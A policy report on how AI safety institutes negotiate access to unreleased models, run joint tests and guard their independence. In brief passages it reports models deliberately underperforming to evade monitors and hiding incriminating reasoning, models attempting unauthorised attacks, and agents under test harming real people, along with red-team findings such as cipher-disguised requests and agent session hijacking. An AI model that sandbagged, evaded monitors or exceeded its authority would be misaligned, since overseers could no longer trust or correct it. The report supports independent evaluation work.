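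**Reasoning records** are the working notes that many models write before they answer, which researchers call the chain of thought. Developers are wary of sharing them because a rival could use them to train a copy. Without them, an institute may be unable to tell whether a model failed a test on purpose. OpenAI found that when testers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors detecting it. The model was also less likely than its predecessor to write incriminating things in its reasoning. The records are therefore weaker evidence than they used to be, but an institute that gives up access to them has to judge from the answers alone.

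**Classifier signals** show a tester when a filter has reacted. If an attack fails, the tester can see whether the filter caught it or the model itself refused, and can adjust the next attempt. Halden worries that the signals would also be a very good guide for a real attacker.

### What deep access produced in 2025

The fullest public account of such access covers AISI and CAISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says both companies provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* summarises what the companies reported.

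AISI tested the biological safeguards on GPT-5 and on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI gave AISI "helpful-only" versions, which do not refuse requests, and the chain of thought of the model that monitors for misuse. AISI attacked the safeguards repeatedly and found more than a dozen vulnerabilities. In response, OpenAI changed the products, how it enforced its policies and how it trained its classifiers.

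CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. Under certain conditions, CAISI could take remote control of a session and impersonate the user by combining ordinary software flaws with a method for hijacking the agent. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

Both institutes also tested several generations of Anthropic's classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found, among other things, that attackers could disguise requests with ciphers, and Anthropic changed the design of the system as a result.

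The companies said these discoveries were possible because the testers had access before release, live classifier signals and a long working relationship with them. That is plausible, but nobody ran the same tests with shallower access for comparison. The testers also found problems that the developers could fix, which are the findings a developer most wants. These findings are weaker evidence of whether a developer would grant the same access to a tester that might conclude the model should not go on sale.

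### Usage limits and engineering support

A limit on how much an institute can use the model can change the result. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, never broke into Zero Energy, but AISI noted that it might have done so with more time, more computing or different prompts. AISI has found more generally that raising the cap on computing changes the capability it measures, so if Halden sets a low cap, its model will look safer than it is.

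The main obstacle is probably a shortage of computing capacity just before a launch, or Halden's fear that someone will collect enough answers to copy the model, rather than money. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful attack cost about $168, so 12 attempts at that price would cost roughly $2,000. Halden could guard against copying by watching for unusual volumes of questions, without capping every test. If it insists on a cap, the institute should at least be free to publish the cap with the results.

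Engineering support is harder to specify. Testers need someone to explain an unfamiliar version of the model and repair a broken connection, and a promise of "reasonable assistance" may not get them that help in launch week. A named engineer who must answer within four hours would be more useful than another day of testing. But an institute should be able to run its tests without Halden's staff present. If it depends on them for every step, they will see which questions it asks and may be able to prepare the next model for those questions.

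### Confidentiality and publication

Halden can reasonably ask an institute to keep Halden's source code, launch date and details of unfixed flaws confidential. The agreement becomes a problem if it defines confidential information so broadly that it covers the institute's own findings. AISI passes findings to Britain's national security agencies, and an agreement that forbade this would remove much of the reason for testing. Hurel and colleagues suggest that testers should be required to tell the developer about dangerous capabilities within a fixed number of hours. An institute can accept that duty if it may tell its own government at the same time.

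Developers also want to read a report before it comes out, so that they can correct mistakes and remove trade secrets. They may need time to repair a flaw. Security researchers often give a company a fixed period to do this before they publish, and an institute should ask for the same arrangement. If Halden may hold back a report until it is satisfied, it has a veto, even if the agreement doesn't call it one.

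The terms of AISI's publishing rights are not public, but its publication dates give some clues. AISI published the GPT-6.2 Astra results on 1 December 2026, 14 days after the model's release. Its first GPT-6 Astra report came out 25 days after release, and its Zero Energy results for that model came out after 89 days. Customers could already buy the model in each case. It is unclear how much of the delay came from OpenAI's review and how much from AISI's own work.

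The September report is more interesting because its findings were unwelcome. OpenAI had presented GPT-6 Astra at launch as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. AISI's simulations, with the classifiers off, found that Astra attempted unauthorised attacks more often than Sol did. The two organisations ran different tests, so both could be right. But whatever right of review OpenAI had did not prevent AISI from publishing a finding at odds with the company's account. AISI also got access to the next model before its release, seven weeks later. One case cannot settle whether developers punish institutes for unwelcome findings, but OpenAI does not seem to have done so here.

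### Sharing with other institutes

If A's agreement with Halden doesn't mention sharing, A probably can't show B or C anything confidential. A's partnership with B cannot fix this, because A owes the duty of confidentiality to Halden. In May 2026, for example, AISI agreed with Australia's institute to share research findings, but that agreement would not release AISI from a promise of confidentiality to a developer.

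Alongside its 2024 agreements, the American institute planned to work with its British counterpart on feedback about safety improvements. A developer that accepts such a plan must expect the two institutes to discuss their findings, though not necessarily to share the model.

Halden has good reason to care who sees the results. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of accidental exposure as high for evaluation data and results, because such material reveals where a model is weak. Halden might therefore let A share its conclusions with named institutes automatically, but share full transcripts only with those that meet a security standard. Access to the model itself would need separate permission. C would then learn some of what A learned without getting instructions for an attack. If A concedes the whole term, C gets nothing and A can't ask B whether a strange result looks right.

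### Security duties

Developers have become stricter about their own security. OpenAI encrypts GPT-6 Astra's checkpoints and monitors all use of the model with tools, and staff can stop work that looks dangerous. It paused internal projects that did not meet the new rules. A company that demands this of its own engineers is unlikely to ask less of a government office abroad.

AISI's security incident of July 2026 gives developers another reason. AI agents under test acted against real people and organisations. AISI contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had gone on for up to three days. AISI has since promised to monitor each test as it runs and says it will no longer grant internet access by default. The agents in the Zero Energy tests had no internet access.

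Hurel and colleagues list duties that a developer could put in a contract. Testers would have to pass a security assessment before getting access and report any breaches, and they might also undergo personal screening. An institute would lose little besides time and money by accepting these duties, though C may not have enough of either. Cutting off testers' internet access would be a bigger loss, because a real attacker would have it. An institute could compromise by accepting connections to approved sites only.

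Logging is the duty to watch out for. Under the framework, testers and developers would share responsibility for recording and reviewing test sessions, and the developer would review patterns in the questions. These measures could catch a thief, but they could also reveal the whole test to Halden, which might then use it to train its next model. Some of B's questions about biological weapons may also be secret in themselves. It would be better for B to keep the detailed logs and show Halden the relevant part after an incident.

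### How access ends

Halden will want to cut off access at once if it suspects a breach or its government orders it to, and no institute can sensibly object to either. But if Halden may also withdraw access without giving a reason, the other terms hold only while Halden is content with the institute. The institute should ask for written reasons and, outside an emergency, some notice. Even a one-line explanation would have helped AISI in September 2026, when outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic or the White House had withheld Mythos 5.1 from it.

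The terms for an ordinary end to the agreement need some care too. Hurel and colleagues recommend accounts that expire automatically, because intruders can easily exploit forgotten ones. They also recommend that testers destroy the developer's data. If "data" includes transcripts of the tests, the institute will have no evidence if someone later disputes its findings. It should keep the right to store those transcripts securely, and to publish what it has already found, after the agreement ends.

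### Three institutes and a 15-day window

Halden offers 15 days of access to A, B and C together. A full evaluation takes each institute eight days: two to set up, then two each on cyberattacks, biology and the strength of the safeguards. Halden lets the institutes decide how to use the time.

If the institutes take turns, each gets only five days, enough to set up, complete one subject and get halfway through the next. After 15 days, they might have three sets of cyber results and nothing on safeguards. If all three work in parallel, they finish on day eight, with a week left for repairs, but Halden has to support three teams at once.

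They could also divide the subjects, with A taking cyber, B biology and C safeguards, so that each needs only four days. They could work in parallel or, if Halden can support only one team at a time, in turn.

| Arrangement | Finished on | Teams at once | Total days of support | Second opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full evaluation in turn | Not finished | 1 | 15 | On part of the work |
| Full evaluation in parallel | Day 8 | 3 | 24 | On everything |
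| Divided, in parallel | Day 4 | 3 | 12 | None |
| Divided, in turn | Day 12 | 1 | 12 | None |
| Divided, then B repeats the cyber tests | Day 6 | 3, then 1 | 14 | On cyber |

Dividing the work halves the support that Halden has to provide, but no institute checks another's work. Even good testers make mistakes, as AISI's setup error in Zero Energy shows. C would also be solely responsible for the safeguards, with only a handful of staff.

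The last arrangement looks like the best use of the window. It adds only two days of support and gives a second opinion on one subject, which the institutes could choose after seeing the first results. B's cyber staff may be weaker than A's, but they might still catch a mistake in A's work. Nine days would remain for Halden to make repairs and for the institutes to test them. But if the institutes disagree strongly about how to test, the parallel evaluation is worth the extra effort, because dividing the work would hide the disagreement.

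The institutes could use any of these arrangements under separate agreements, as long as Halden gave them the same dates and let them share results.

### Which terms to negotiate together

Joint bargaining is most likely to win terms that Halden can meet once for all the institutes. Halden can identify the tested checkpoint in one notice and prepare one version without safeguards. A single security standard would also let it inspect all three institutes against the same list. C might gain the most, since it could use an environment that A had already secured. Permission to share findings also suits joint bargaining, because it is of no use to A unless B and C can accept what A sends.

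A common minimum length for the access window works better than a single fixed length. A may need three weeks for cyber tests when C has only one week of work, and a shared calendar makes it more likely that one delay will hold up everyone.

Terms on publication are safer in separate agreements. If institutes A, B and C share one right of review, a dispute over B's biology findings could delay A's cyber report. Their countries' laws on official secrets and freedom of information will also differ, so a joint confidentiality clause would tend to follow the strictest country's law. For the same reason, each institute should separately settle what it may tell its government.

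The right to withdraw access should also apply to each institute separately, even where the institutes have agreed on a common security standard. If C loses a password, Halden should be able to suspend C that afternoon without interrupting A and B, which have done nothing wrong and may be halfway through an eight-day test. Under a joint agreement, all three can follow the same security rules while a breach by one ends only that institute's access. Halden may resist if they all use the same environment, since an intruder who got in with C's password could reach A's work. The institutes would then have to pay for separate accounts and storage, and lose some of the savings from sharing an environment.

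## Testing together and sharing results

Once institutes A, B and C all have access to Halden's model, they can test it together, whether they signed one agreement or three. The Network's members have run three joint exercises since 2024, which are the best evidence of how joint tests work and what goes wrong.

### The steps of a joint test

The institutes first choose a model and some tasks. Most tasks come from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or problems with a scoring method. The institutes then agree on settings, such as the wording of the instructions, the number of attempts at each task and the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. They also limit how many tokens (words or parts of words) the model can produce. Any of these choices can change a score by several points.

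Testers should write down the settings before anyone sees a result, because afterwards it is tempting to prefer the ones that gave the expected answer. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), the Network's guide to testing, also recommends approving the experiments and a draft report before setting up the model.

The institutes can then each run every test, or split the tests by subject, language or setting. In the Network's exercises, one institute often ran the model and sent the answers to the others to grade. This saves the others the cost of computing, but they cannot ask the model follow-up questions.

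If the scores differ, the institutes exchange code and transcripts and look for the cause. An institute that made a mistake corrects it and runs the test again. If two institutes made different but reasonable choices, both scores are worth publishing along with the settings. Sometimes the graders disagree about whether an answer is dangerous, and averaging their scores would hide the disagreement from readers.

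Before publishing, the institutes have to decide whether to name the model, whether to give each institute's score or only a common one, and which details would be too useful to an attacker.

### The November 2024 pilot

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint testing exercise, with input from other members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the work, which ran from October to November 2024 with weekly meetings. The institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, whose developer, Meta, had already published its weights.

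All three institutes tested the model on school maths problems (the GSM8K benchmark) and reading questions, some of which had no answer in the text (SQuAD2.0). The members knew these benchmarks were probably too easy to tell good models apart, but wanted to try out the process. The report gives margins of error for the American and British scores but not the number of questions.

| Institute | Maths, first score (%) | Maths, final score (%) | Reading score (out of 100) |
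|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 |

In the maths test, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same examples, but Singapore's first score was 6.5 points lower. After exchanging code and logs, the institutes found that they had set different token limits and that their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text differently. Singapore's score then rose to 96.2.

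Almost all of the gap between the Singaporean and American scores therefore came from differences between the testers. An institute working alone would have had little reason to doubt a score of 89.9. If the benchmark had measured skill at making weapons, the same mistake would have made the model look safer than it was. The British score stayed 1.6 points below the American one, which is more than their two margins of error combined.

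The reading scores differed because the institutes had deliberately prepared the model in different ways. The American team had it reason before answering and spent extra time refining the instructions, while the other two teams used basic instructions. None of the three scores was wrong, but the American score better indicates what a determined user could get from the model, which matters most when the ability is dangerous.

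The US institute also ran a test in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but the worked examples were all in English, which may have contributed to the gap.

### The February 2025 exercise in ten languages

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, the larger part of which tested whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) summarises the whole exercise, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the larger part.

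The models were Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), both with published weights. The full set had 699 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. Members produced more than 6,000 translated prompts, although some languages got only part of the set. Singapore ran both models in all ten languages, and Australia and Japan ran their own tests in Mandarin and Japanese. A third model graded the answers, and then people fluent in each language checked its grades.

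On average, the human graders accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were generally slightly weaker in other languages than in English, most clearly against attempts to bypass them, but the models protected privacy less well in English than in some other languages.

The automated grader disagreed with the human graders on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. Its most common mistake was to accept answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one prompt, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked about using it for a DNA test. The model urged caution but also explained what kind of hair sample would work. The automated grader accepted this answer, but the human grader did not.

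Canada's graders found a problem with one of the copyright prompts, about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. The right answer to such a prompt depends on the country, and a lead institute working alone could easily have missed this.

Britain led a smaller cybersecurity strand, which tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and on a benchmark of 13,000 prompts that France had built for its own use. The model attempted each Cybench puzzle ten times in English and ten in Korean, for 800 attempts in total, and each prompt in the French benchmark ten times, for 130,000. The summary gives no scores, but it reports that agreeing on prompts in advance and using the same software, AISI's Inspect, made the results quicker to review.

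### The July 2025 exercise on agents

The third exercise tested agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a task in several steps. Every member except the United States took part. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. In one task, the agent had to post tweets from a file, and one of them contained a password. A safe agent would leave the password out or ask the user what to do.

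The larger model passed 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. An agent could fail by doing something harmful, but also by refusing a harmless request or using a tool badly. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in such a technical failure. The pass rate therefore doesn't separate unsafe behavior from lack of skill, and a more skilled agent might pass more tasks or might only do more harm. Some agents also identified the test as a simulation, so they might behave differently with real tools.

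Two further models also graded the agents, and their grades differed from the human graders' on about 23% and 28% of tasks, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The organisers kept the automated grades off the main grading sheet to avoid influencing the human graders, a lesson from the previous exercise.

Britain led the cybersecurity strand. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models, E and F, on Cybench and on Intercode, a set of 79 mostly easier hacking tasks, making ten attempts at each task. They began with the same settings, then each varied different ones. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million hardly helped. Model E solved fewer tasks at high temperatures. But Korea, which worked on the fraud and leakage tasks, found that temperature did not significantly affect another model's safety.

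Some of the failures were the testers' fault. Both models failed one Intercode task on every attempt, probably because the test environment could not download a file the task required. In another task, the instructions misnamed a file, which caused four of one model's ten attempts to fail. A keyword search of the Intercode transcripts found signs of such faults in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. A stronger model could probably have worked around many of these faults, but the published scores may be too low.

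Seah and colleagues found that Model E got worse as the temperature rose and Model F did not, but UK AISI's summary mistakenly swaps the two models. The mistake was published even though nine public bodies took part in the exercise.

### Were the models already public?

| Exercise | Led by | Models | Size | Already public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | Llama-3.1 405B | Three benchmarks | Yes |
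| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan and UK | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Over 6,000 translated prompts and 130,800 cyber runs | Yes |
| July 2025 | Singapore and UK | Six unnamed models in the main tests | 156 agent tasks in each of nine languages, and 119 cyber tasks | Four yes, two probably |

The two uncertain cases are the larger agent and one of the graders in the third exercise. Their developers had not published the weights, but companies sell access to many such models to anyone with an account. Seah and colleagues mention no special access, and they cite the developers' statements about the languages each model supports, which suggests that both models were publicly available. Singapore and Korea each ran both models, which would have been easy if they were on sale.

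The exercises therefore tested shared methods, not the institutes' ability to obtain access to models. As far as the reports show, no institute had to persuade a developer to hand over an unreleased model, so the exercises are not evidence for or against joint bargaining.

There seems to have been no fourth exercise. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, looked for others up to October 2026 and found none. Two members, the Singaporean and Korean institutes, did continue the work on their own. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes their joint test of how agents handle sensitive information in 12 routine tasks, such as setting up a new employee.

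The exercises also took too long to repeat within an access window. The pilot needed weekly meetings over two months for three well-known benchmarks, while AISI ran its cyber tests of GPT-6.2 Astra in four days. A, B and C would have to translate prompts, agree on settings and try out their software on a public model before Halden's window opened. Helping with this preparation is probably the most useful thing the Network's exercises can do for testing before release.

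However, the exercises are a poor guide to publishing results. The second named its two models but did not reveal which model got which score, and the third did not name any models. Withholding these details is reasonable when the aim is to improve methods, but an institute that accepted the same condition from Halden could not warn the public about a particular model.

### Who ran the models

Adan and colleagues recorded what each member did in each of the three exercises. The institutes that led the exercises also ran the models and wrote most of the grading rules. Kenya and Canada have no recorded runs in any of them. In the third exercise, Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, and translated the full set into Kiswahili, but Singapore ran the tasks and designed the grading. The automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

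The researchers conclude that taking part in an evaluation does not give an institute control over it. They recommend that every participant get direct access to the model and lead at least part of the work. But their evidence comes from published reports, which may leave out some of what the smaller institutes did and do not show whether Kenya or Canada wanted to run the models. Canada is also rich, so a lack of money cannot be the whole explanation.

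Most of these models were free to download, so Kenya could have repeated much of the work if it had the computers and staff. For an unreleased model, it would also have needed the developer's permission. If only A had Halden's model, C could write good tasks but could not check what A did with them.

### Testing before release in 2024

The British and American institutes tested unreleased models together in 2024. At first, the British institute only shared its own results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the American institute, as SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute* notes.

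Joint tests followed once the American institute had its own agreements with the developers. On 19 November, AISI announced a joint pre-deployment evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and on 18 December it announced one of OpenAI's o1.

The first announcement, about an Anthropic model that two institutes had tested before its release, came a day before the Network reported on Llama, a model that anybody could download. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) dates the Network's report to 20 November. The two institutes had also helped lead the Llama exercise. They could test Anthropic's model together because each had its own arrangement with the company, and there is no sign that they negotiated jointly for access.

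These tests show that two institutes can work together on an unreleased model, but the tests are two years old. AISI has not announced another joint pre-deployment evaluation with the American institute since the one of o1. Both institutes need access at about the same time to test together before a model's launch. The White House's September 2026 request to make AISI wait would have ruled out joint testing before launch.

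### Kimi K3

In July 2026, the two institutes together tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released it on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The institutes published their preliminary assessment of the model's hacking ability on 23 July, according to CAISI (2026).

An institute does not need to negotiate for access to a model whose weights are published, because it can run its own copy if it has suitable hardware and complies with the licence. The developer cannot shorten the test, cap the number of questions or read the transcripts, and no government can end the test by putting pressure on the developer. However, the institute gets the model no earlier than the public does, including criminals.

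The institutes tested Kimi K3 in the week before they could download it. Because of how the model was hosted, they ran only some of their cyber tests, and they based their estimate of its overall ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. The AI Security Institute planned to test it in the usual way once the weights were released. Moonshot later published them under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

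In the benchmark, models try to turn known flaws in Chrome's code into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open model at hacking a month earlier. Kimi K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, which lets an intruder run any program on the target. The strongest models managed this in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

The institutes also had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any part of the attack.

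The comparison still depended on negotiated access, because the institutes had tested the American models with safeguards off, which ordinary customers cannot do. Without the developers' cooperation, the institutes could have measured Kimi K3, but would have found it much harder to tell how far it was behind the American models. An institute that tested only open models would have the same difficulty.

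The assessment gives a single set of scores under both institutes' names and does not show which institute ran which tests. The institutes may have checked each other's work carefully, but readers cannot see whether they ever disagreed.

### What a second tester adds

The maths scores from 2024 are the best argument for repeating a test. Singapore's partners helped it find a fault that had lowered its scores by more than six points, which was possible because the institutes had used different code. If all three had used Singapore's original program, they would probably have got similarly low scores and taken the agreement as confirmation.

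The Network has since moved towards common tools, because the pilot's members had spent time tracing differences from which they learned nothing about the model. But a fault in shared software affects every score. In the 2025 cyber tests, the testers found a misnamed file by reading transcripts. Comparing scores would not have exposed it, because Britain, Australia and the EU all used the same benchmarks. Their version of Cybench came from CAISI, so American code affected the results even though the United States did not take part.

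Institutes can get most of the benefit of both approaches by starting with common tools and then having one institute repeat some of the tasks with its own. In the 15-day plan for Halden's model, B repeats A's cyber tests. If B uses A's code, it can check whether A's results were due to chance, but it will repeat any mistake in A's setup. B should therefore write its own instructions and scoring program for at least a few of the tasks. The institutes should also do some of the grading separately. The DNA and copyright examples show that people notice things an automated grader misses, and that people in different countries notice different things.

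### The July 2026 best-practice guide

The Network drew on its members' work for the guide it completed in July 2026. NAAIMES wrote it for third-party evaluators (testers other than the developer) who run existing automated tests on language models.

The guide advises evaluators to decide what they want to measure before choosing a benchmark, and to check that the benchmark measures it. They should score every model the same way but need not always give every model the same instructions, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. This problem led to the different reading scores in 2024.

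Evaluators should also keep the questions they use to improve their prompts separate from the ones they use for the final score. Otherwise they may tune the prompts to the test and overstate the model's ability. As a starting point, the guide suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final test.

Other advice comes from problems in the joint exercises. Evaluators should start with small trial runs, check automated grades against human ones, and read the transcripts of failed attempts. They should keep full logs and record the model's version, its settings and whether its safeguards were on.

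The guide leaves out much of the work institutes do before a release, including attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, and studies of whether a model helps people carry out dangerous tasks. The AI Security Institute expects the Network's next guidance to focus particularly on agents.

The guide has no advice on how to obtain an unreleased model, how to approach a developer, how long a test should last or what to do after a refusal. It tells evaluators to justify having the safeguards on or off, but an institute can make that choice only if the developer allows it.

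Institutes could still use the guide in negotiations. If Halden wanted A to delete its transcripts or limit itself to one attempt per task, A could point out that ten governments and government bodies recommend full logs and repeated trials. B and C could make the same point in their own talks without a joint agreement. Halden would not have to accept, since the guide is voluntary and addressed to evaluators, but it would find the request harder to dismiss as one institute's preference.

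## Keeping a shared channel from weakening independence

Suppose institutes A, B and C sign one agreement with the developer Halden, which deals only with A's office. C gets access to a model it could not have got alone, and Halden's engineers have less correspondence to handle. But A's office becomes a single point of influence, meaning a shared channel through which one party can affect the access or findings of every institute that uses it. That party could be Halden, Halden's home government or A itself.

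### How one channel reaches every institute

The crudest way for a developer to use a shared channel to weaken an institute's independence is to threaten to withdraw access. Suppose institute B finds that a model from the developer Halden gives dangerous help with a virus, and B wants to publish. If B has its own agreement, Halden can threaten only B's access. Under the joint agreement, Halden can tell A's office, without speaking to B, that it is reconsidering the whole arrangement. A and C have no dispute with Halden, but they now have a reason to ask B to tone down its report.

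There is no published case of a developer using a shared channel to weaken the institutes' independence. Governments have come closer. The US order of June 2026 cut off every foreign user of two models at once, and the September request went from one White House office to two companies. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes a shift of power from the companies to the government. But nobody has reported that the US government wanted a finding softened, and it did not need a joint agreement because it could act through the developers.

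The closest thing to a punishment is Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 from AISI, weeks after AISI reported on Mythos 5's misbehaviour. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) notes that Anthropic neither explained the decision nor linked it to those findings. Retaliation is possible, but American policy is a more likely explanation.

One party can also **control what the institutes test**. If Halden builds the shared test environment, its choice of tools, time limits and model version affects every result. If A writes the test plan and leaves out long tasks, nobody runs them. The Network's exercises have already shown that an accidental fault in shared software can affect several institutes, and a deliberate omission would spread the same way.

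Developers have begun to take part in this work. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, its statement on the May 2026 agreements, Microsoft says it will help to advance shared testing priorities and methods through the Network, and plans to develop frameworks, datasets and workflows with the American testers. Microsoft announced the plan openly, it knows a lot about testing, and the institutes can ignore its advice, so the plan is not evidence of capture. The plausible risk is that a developer steers common tests towards problems it has already solved, or trains its next model on material it helped to write. Institutes can reduce that risk by keeping some tests secret from every developer.

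Under a single publication review, if Halden persuades A's office to drop a paragraph about B's virus test, the paragraph disappears for all three institutes. If each institute published its own report, Halden would have to persuade each one separately.

**Reliance on a lead institute** can develop without pressure from anyone. If institute A runs the model and sends institutes B and C a summary, B and C cannot tell whether A missed something or decided it was unimportant. In the best-documented example, European aviation regulators relied on American ones before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed.

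Self-censorship is the hardest loss of independence to document. Staff at institute B might choose a milder word or skip a test to be invited back, and they would not put the reason in an email. A shared channel adds pressure from colleagues, because institute C could lose its only access if B is blunt.

AISI's record gives some evidence against self-censorship. On 23 October 2026 it published an investigation of Mythos 5's misbehaviour, less than two weeks after the news that its access to unreleased American models was returning. AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) treats failures in the model's behaviour as a contributing cause, and notes that Anthropic did its own analysis independently. An institute set on pleasing Anthropic would probably not have published the investigation. However, the incident was already public and AISI's own security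 had failed, so AISI also had a reason to examine the model's part in it. Findings that an institute never publishes would be better evidence, but outsiders cannot see them.

### The arithmetic of shared failure

Suppose all three institutes find the same dangerous ability in Halden's model, and each has a 20% chance of softening its report for reasons of its own, such as a minister's worries. If those chances are independent, all three will soften their reports 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time, so the public will get at least one frank report 99.2% of the time.

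If there is also a 10% chance that pressure through a shared channel softens all three institutes at once, and they otherwise behave as before, the chance that all three soften rises from 0.8% to 10% + (90% × 0.8%), or about 10.7%, which is about 13 times as high.

The shared channel may also have a good effect, if institutes feel braver in a group. Suppose membership cuts each institute's own chance of softening from 20% to 5%:

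| Arrangement | Each institute's own chance | Chance of shared pressure | All three soften | Average number of soft reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 20% | 0% | 0.8% | 0.60 |
| Shared | 20% | 10% | 10.7% | 0.84 |
| Shared, with braver members | 5% | 10% | 10.0% | 0.44 |

With braver members, institutes that share a channel publish fewer soft reports on average than they would separately, but there is still a 10% chance that none of them publishes a frank one. Even braver members could not bring that chance below the chance of shared pressure. Separate institutes are much safer if one frank report is enough to get a flaw fixed, but the average number of soft reports matters more if officials act only when several institutes agree.

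The invented figures overstate the advantage of separate institutes, partly because they assume that the institutes face unrelated pressures. All of them may be worried about the same developer and the same American officials. If there is a 5% chance that pressure reaches all three even without a shared channel, all three soften about 5.8% of the time, and the shared channel roughly doubles the risk instead of multiplying it by 13.

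The figures also assume that all three institutes ran the same test. If only A tested for cyberattacks, the chance of losing a frank report on them is A's 20%, however many contracts there are. Institutes that divide the work to save time lose most of the protection that separate agreements would provide.

### The risk of standing alone

Institutes with separate agreements face a different risk, because Halden can deal with them one by one. It can tell B that A has accepted a veto over publication. B cannot check this because A's contract is confidential, so B gives in. Halden can then show A what B signed. There is no published case of a developer doing this to government institutes, though it would be hard to detect because the contracts are secret.

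Halden can also drop an institute it dislikes. In the earlier example, testing is worth 13 to Halden if three institutes take part, 12 if two do and 10 if only one does. Halden therefore loses 1 by dropping the first critic and 2 by dropping the second. It would lose the remaining 10 by dropping the last institute, but that institute has seen what happened to the others and may be reluctant to criticize Halden.

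Dropping one institute could harm findings more than a shared channel would. Suppose Halden drops A after a harsh report, and B and C each become 50% likely to soften their next report, up from 20%. Both would then soften their reports 25% of the time, compared with 10.7% under shared pressure. AISI's exclusion in September 2026 shows only that one institute can lose access while other testers keep theirs.

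### Why several regulators may be harder to corrupt

Economists have studied a similar problem in the regulation of companies. In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, Laffont and Martimort (1999) asked whether a government can hinder secret deals between a firm and its regulator by splitting the regulator's job. They assumed that regulators are self-interested and would accept a reward for hiding what they know. They concluded that splitting the job can make such deals less attractive and leave society better off.

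In a simplified example with invented numbers, a firm has two secrets. Keeping both is worth 10 to the firm, but keeping only one is worth 2, because exposing the other does most of the damage. A regulator that knows both secrets could demand up to 10 for its silence, so the government must offer it a reward of 10 for honesty.

The government could instead have two regulators, each knowing one secret but not what the other will do. A regulator's silence is worth 8 to the firm (10 minus 2) if the other keeps quiet, but only 2 if the other reports. A regulator that wants to be certain the firm will accept can therefore ask for no more than 2 for its silence. A reward of 2 keeps each regulator honest, so the government pays 4 in total instead of 10.

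The result depends on the word "certain". Laffont and Martimort found that it holds for different kinds of firm and different orders of events, as long as regulators make "safe" offers, which the firm accepts whatever its circumstances. A bolder regulator could ask for 8, betting that its colleague is also keeping quiet. If it puts the chance of that at one in two, the bet is worth 4 on average, and a reward of 2 is no longer enough to keep it honest.

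Separate bargaining also has drawbacks. *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999) models two regulators of one firm, one of which moves before the other. Compared with a single regulator, they leave the firm less of the extra profit it makes from knowing its business better than they do, but the outcome is less efficient. Martimort argues that governments accept this trade-off because they find it hard to commit themselves to future policy. For Halden, the inefficiency would come from several institutes making demands without taking account of one another's.

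These theoretical models fit AI institutes only loosely. In the theory, one government designs the regulators, but A, B and C answer to three governments, and nobody can assign them their tasks. Halden also offers access rather than money, and an institute may soften a report without any deal.

In the theory, separation works because neither regulator knows what the other will report. If A, B and C show each other drafts as they go, each learns how much its silence would be worth, and they can more easily agree to stay silent together. They still need to compare results at some point to catch mistakes. Each could store a dated copy of its findings before seeing the others', which would take almost no effort and keep the benefits of both separation and comparison.

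### What happened with the Boeing 737 MAX

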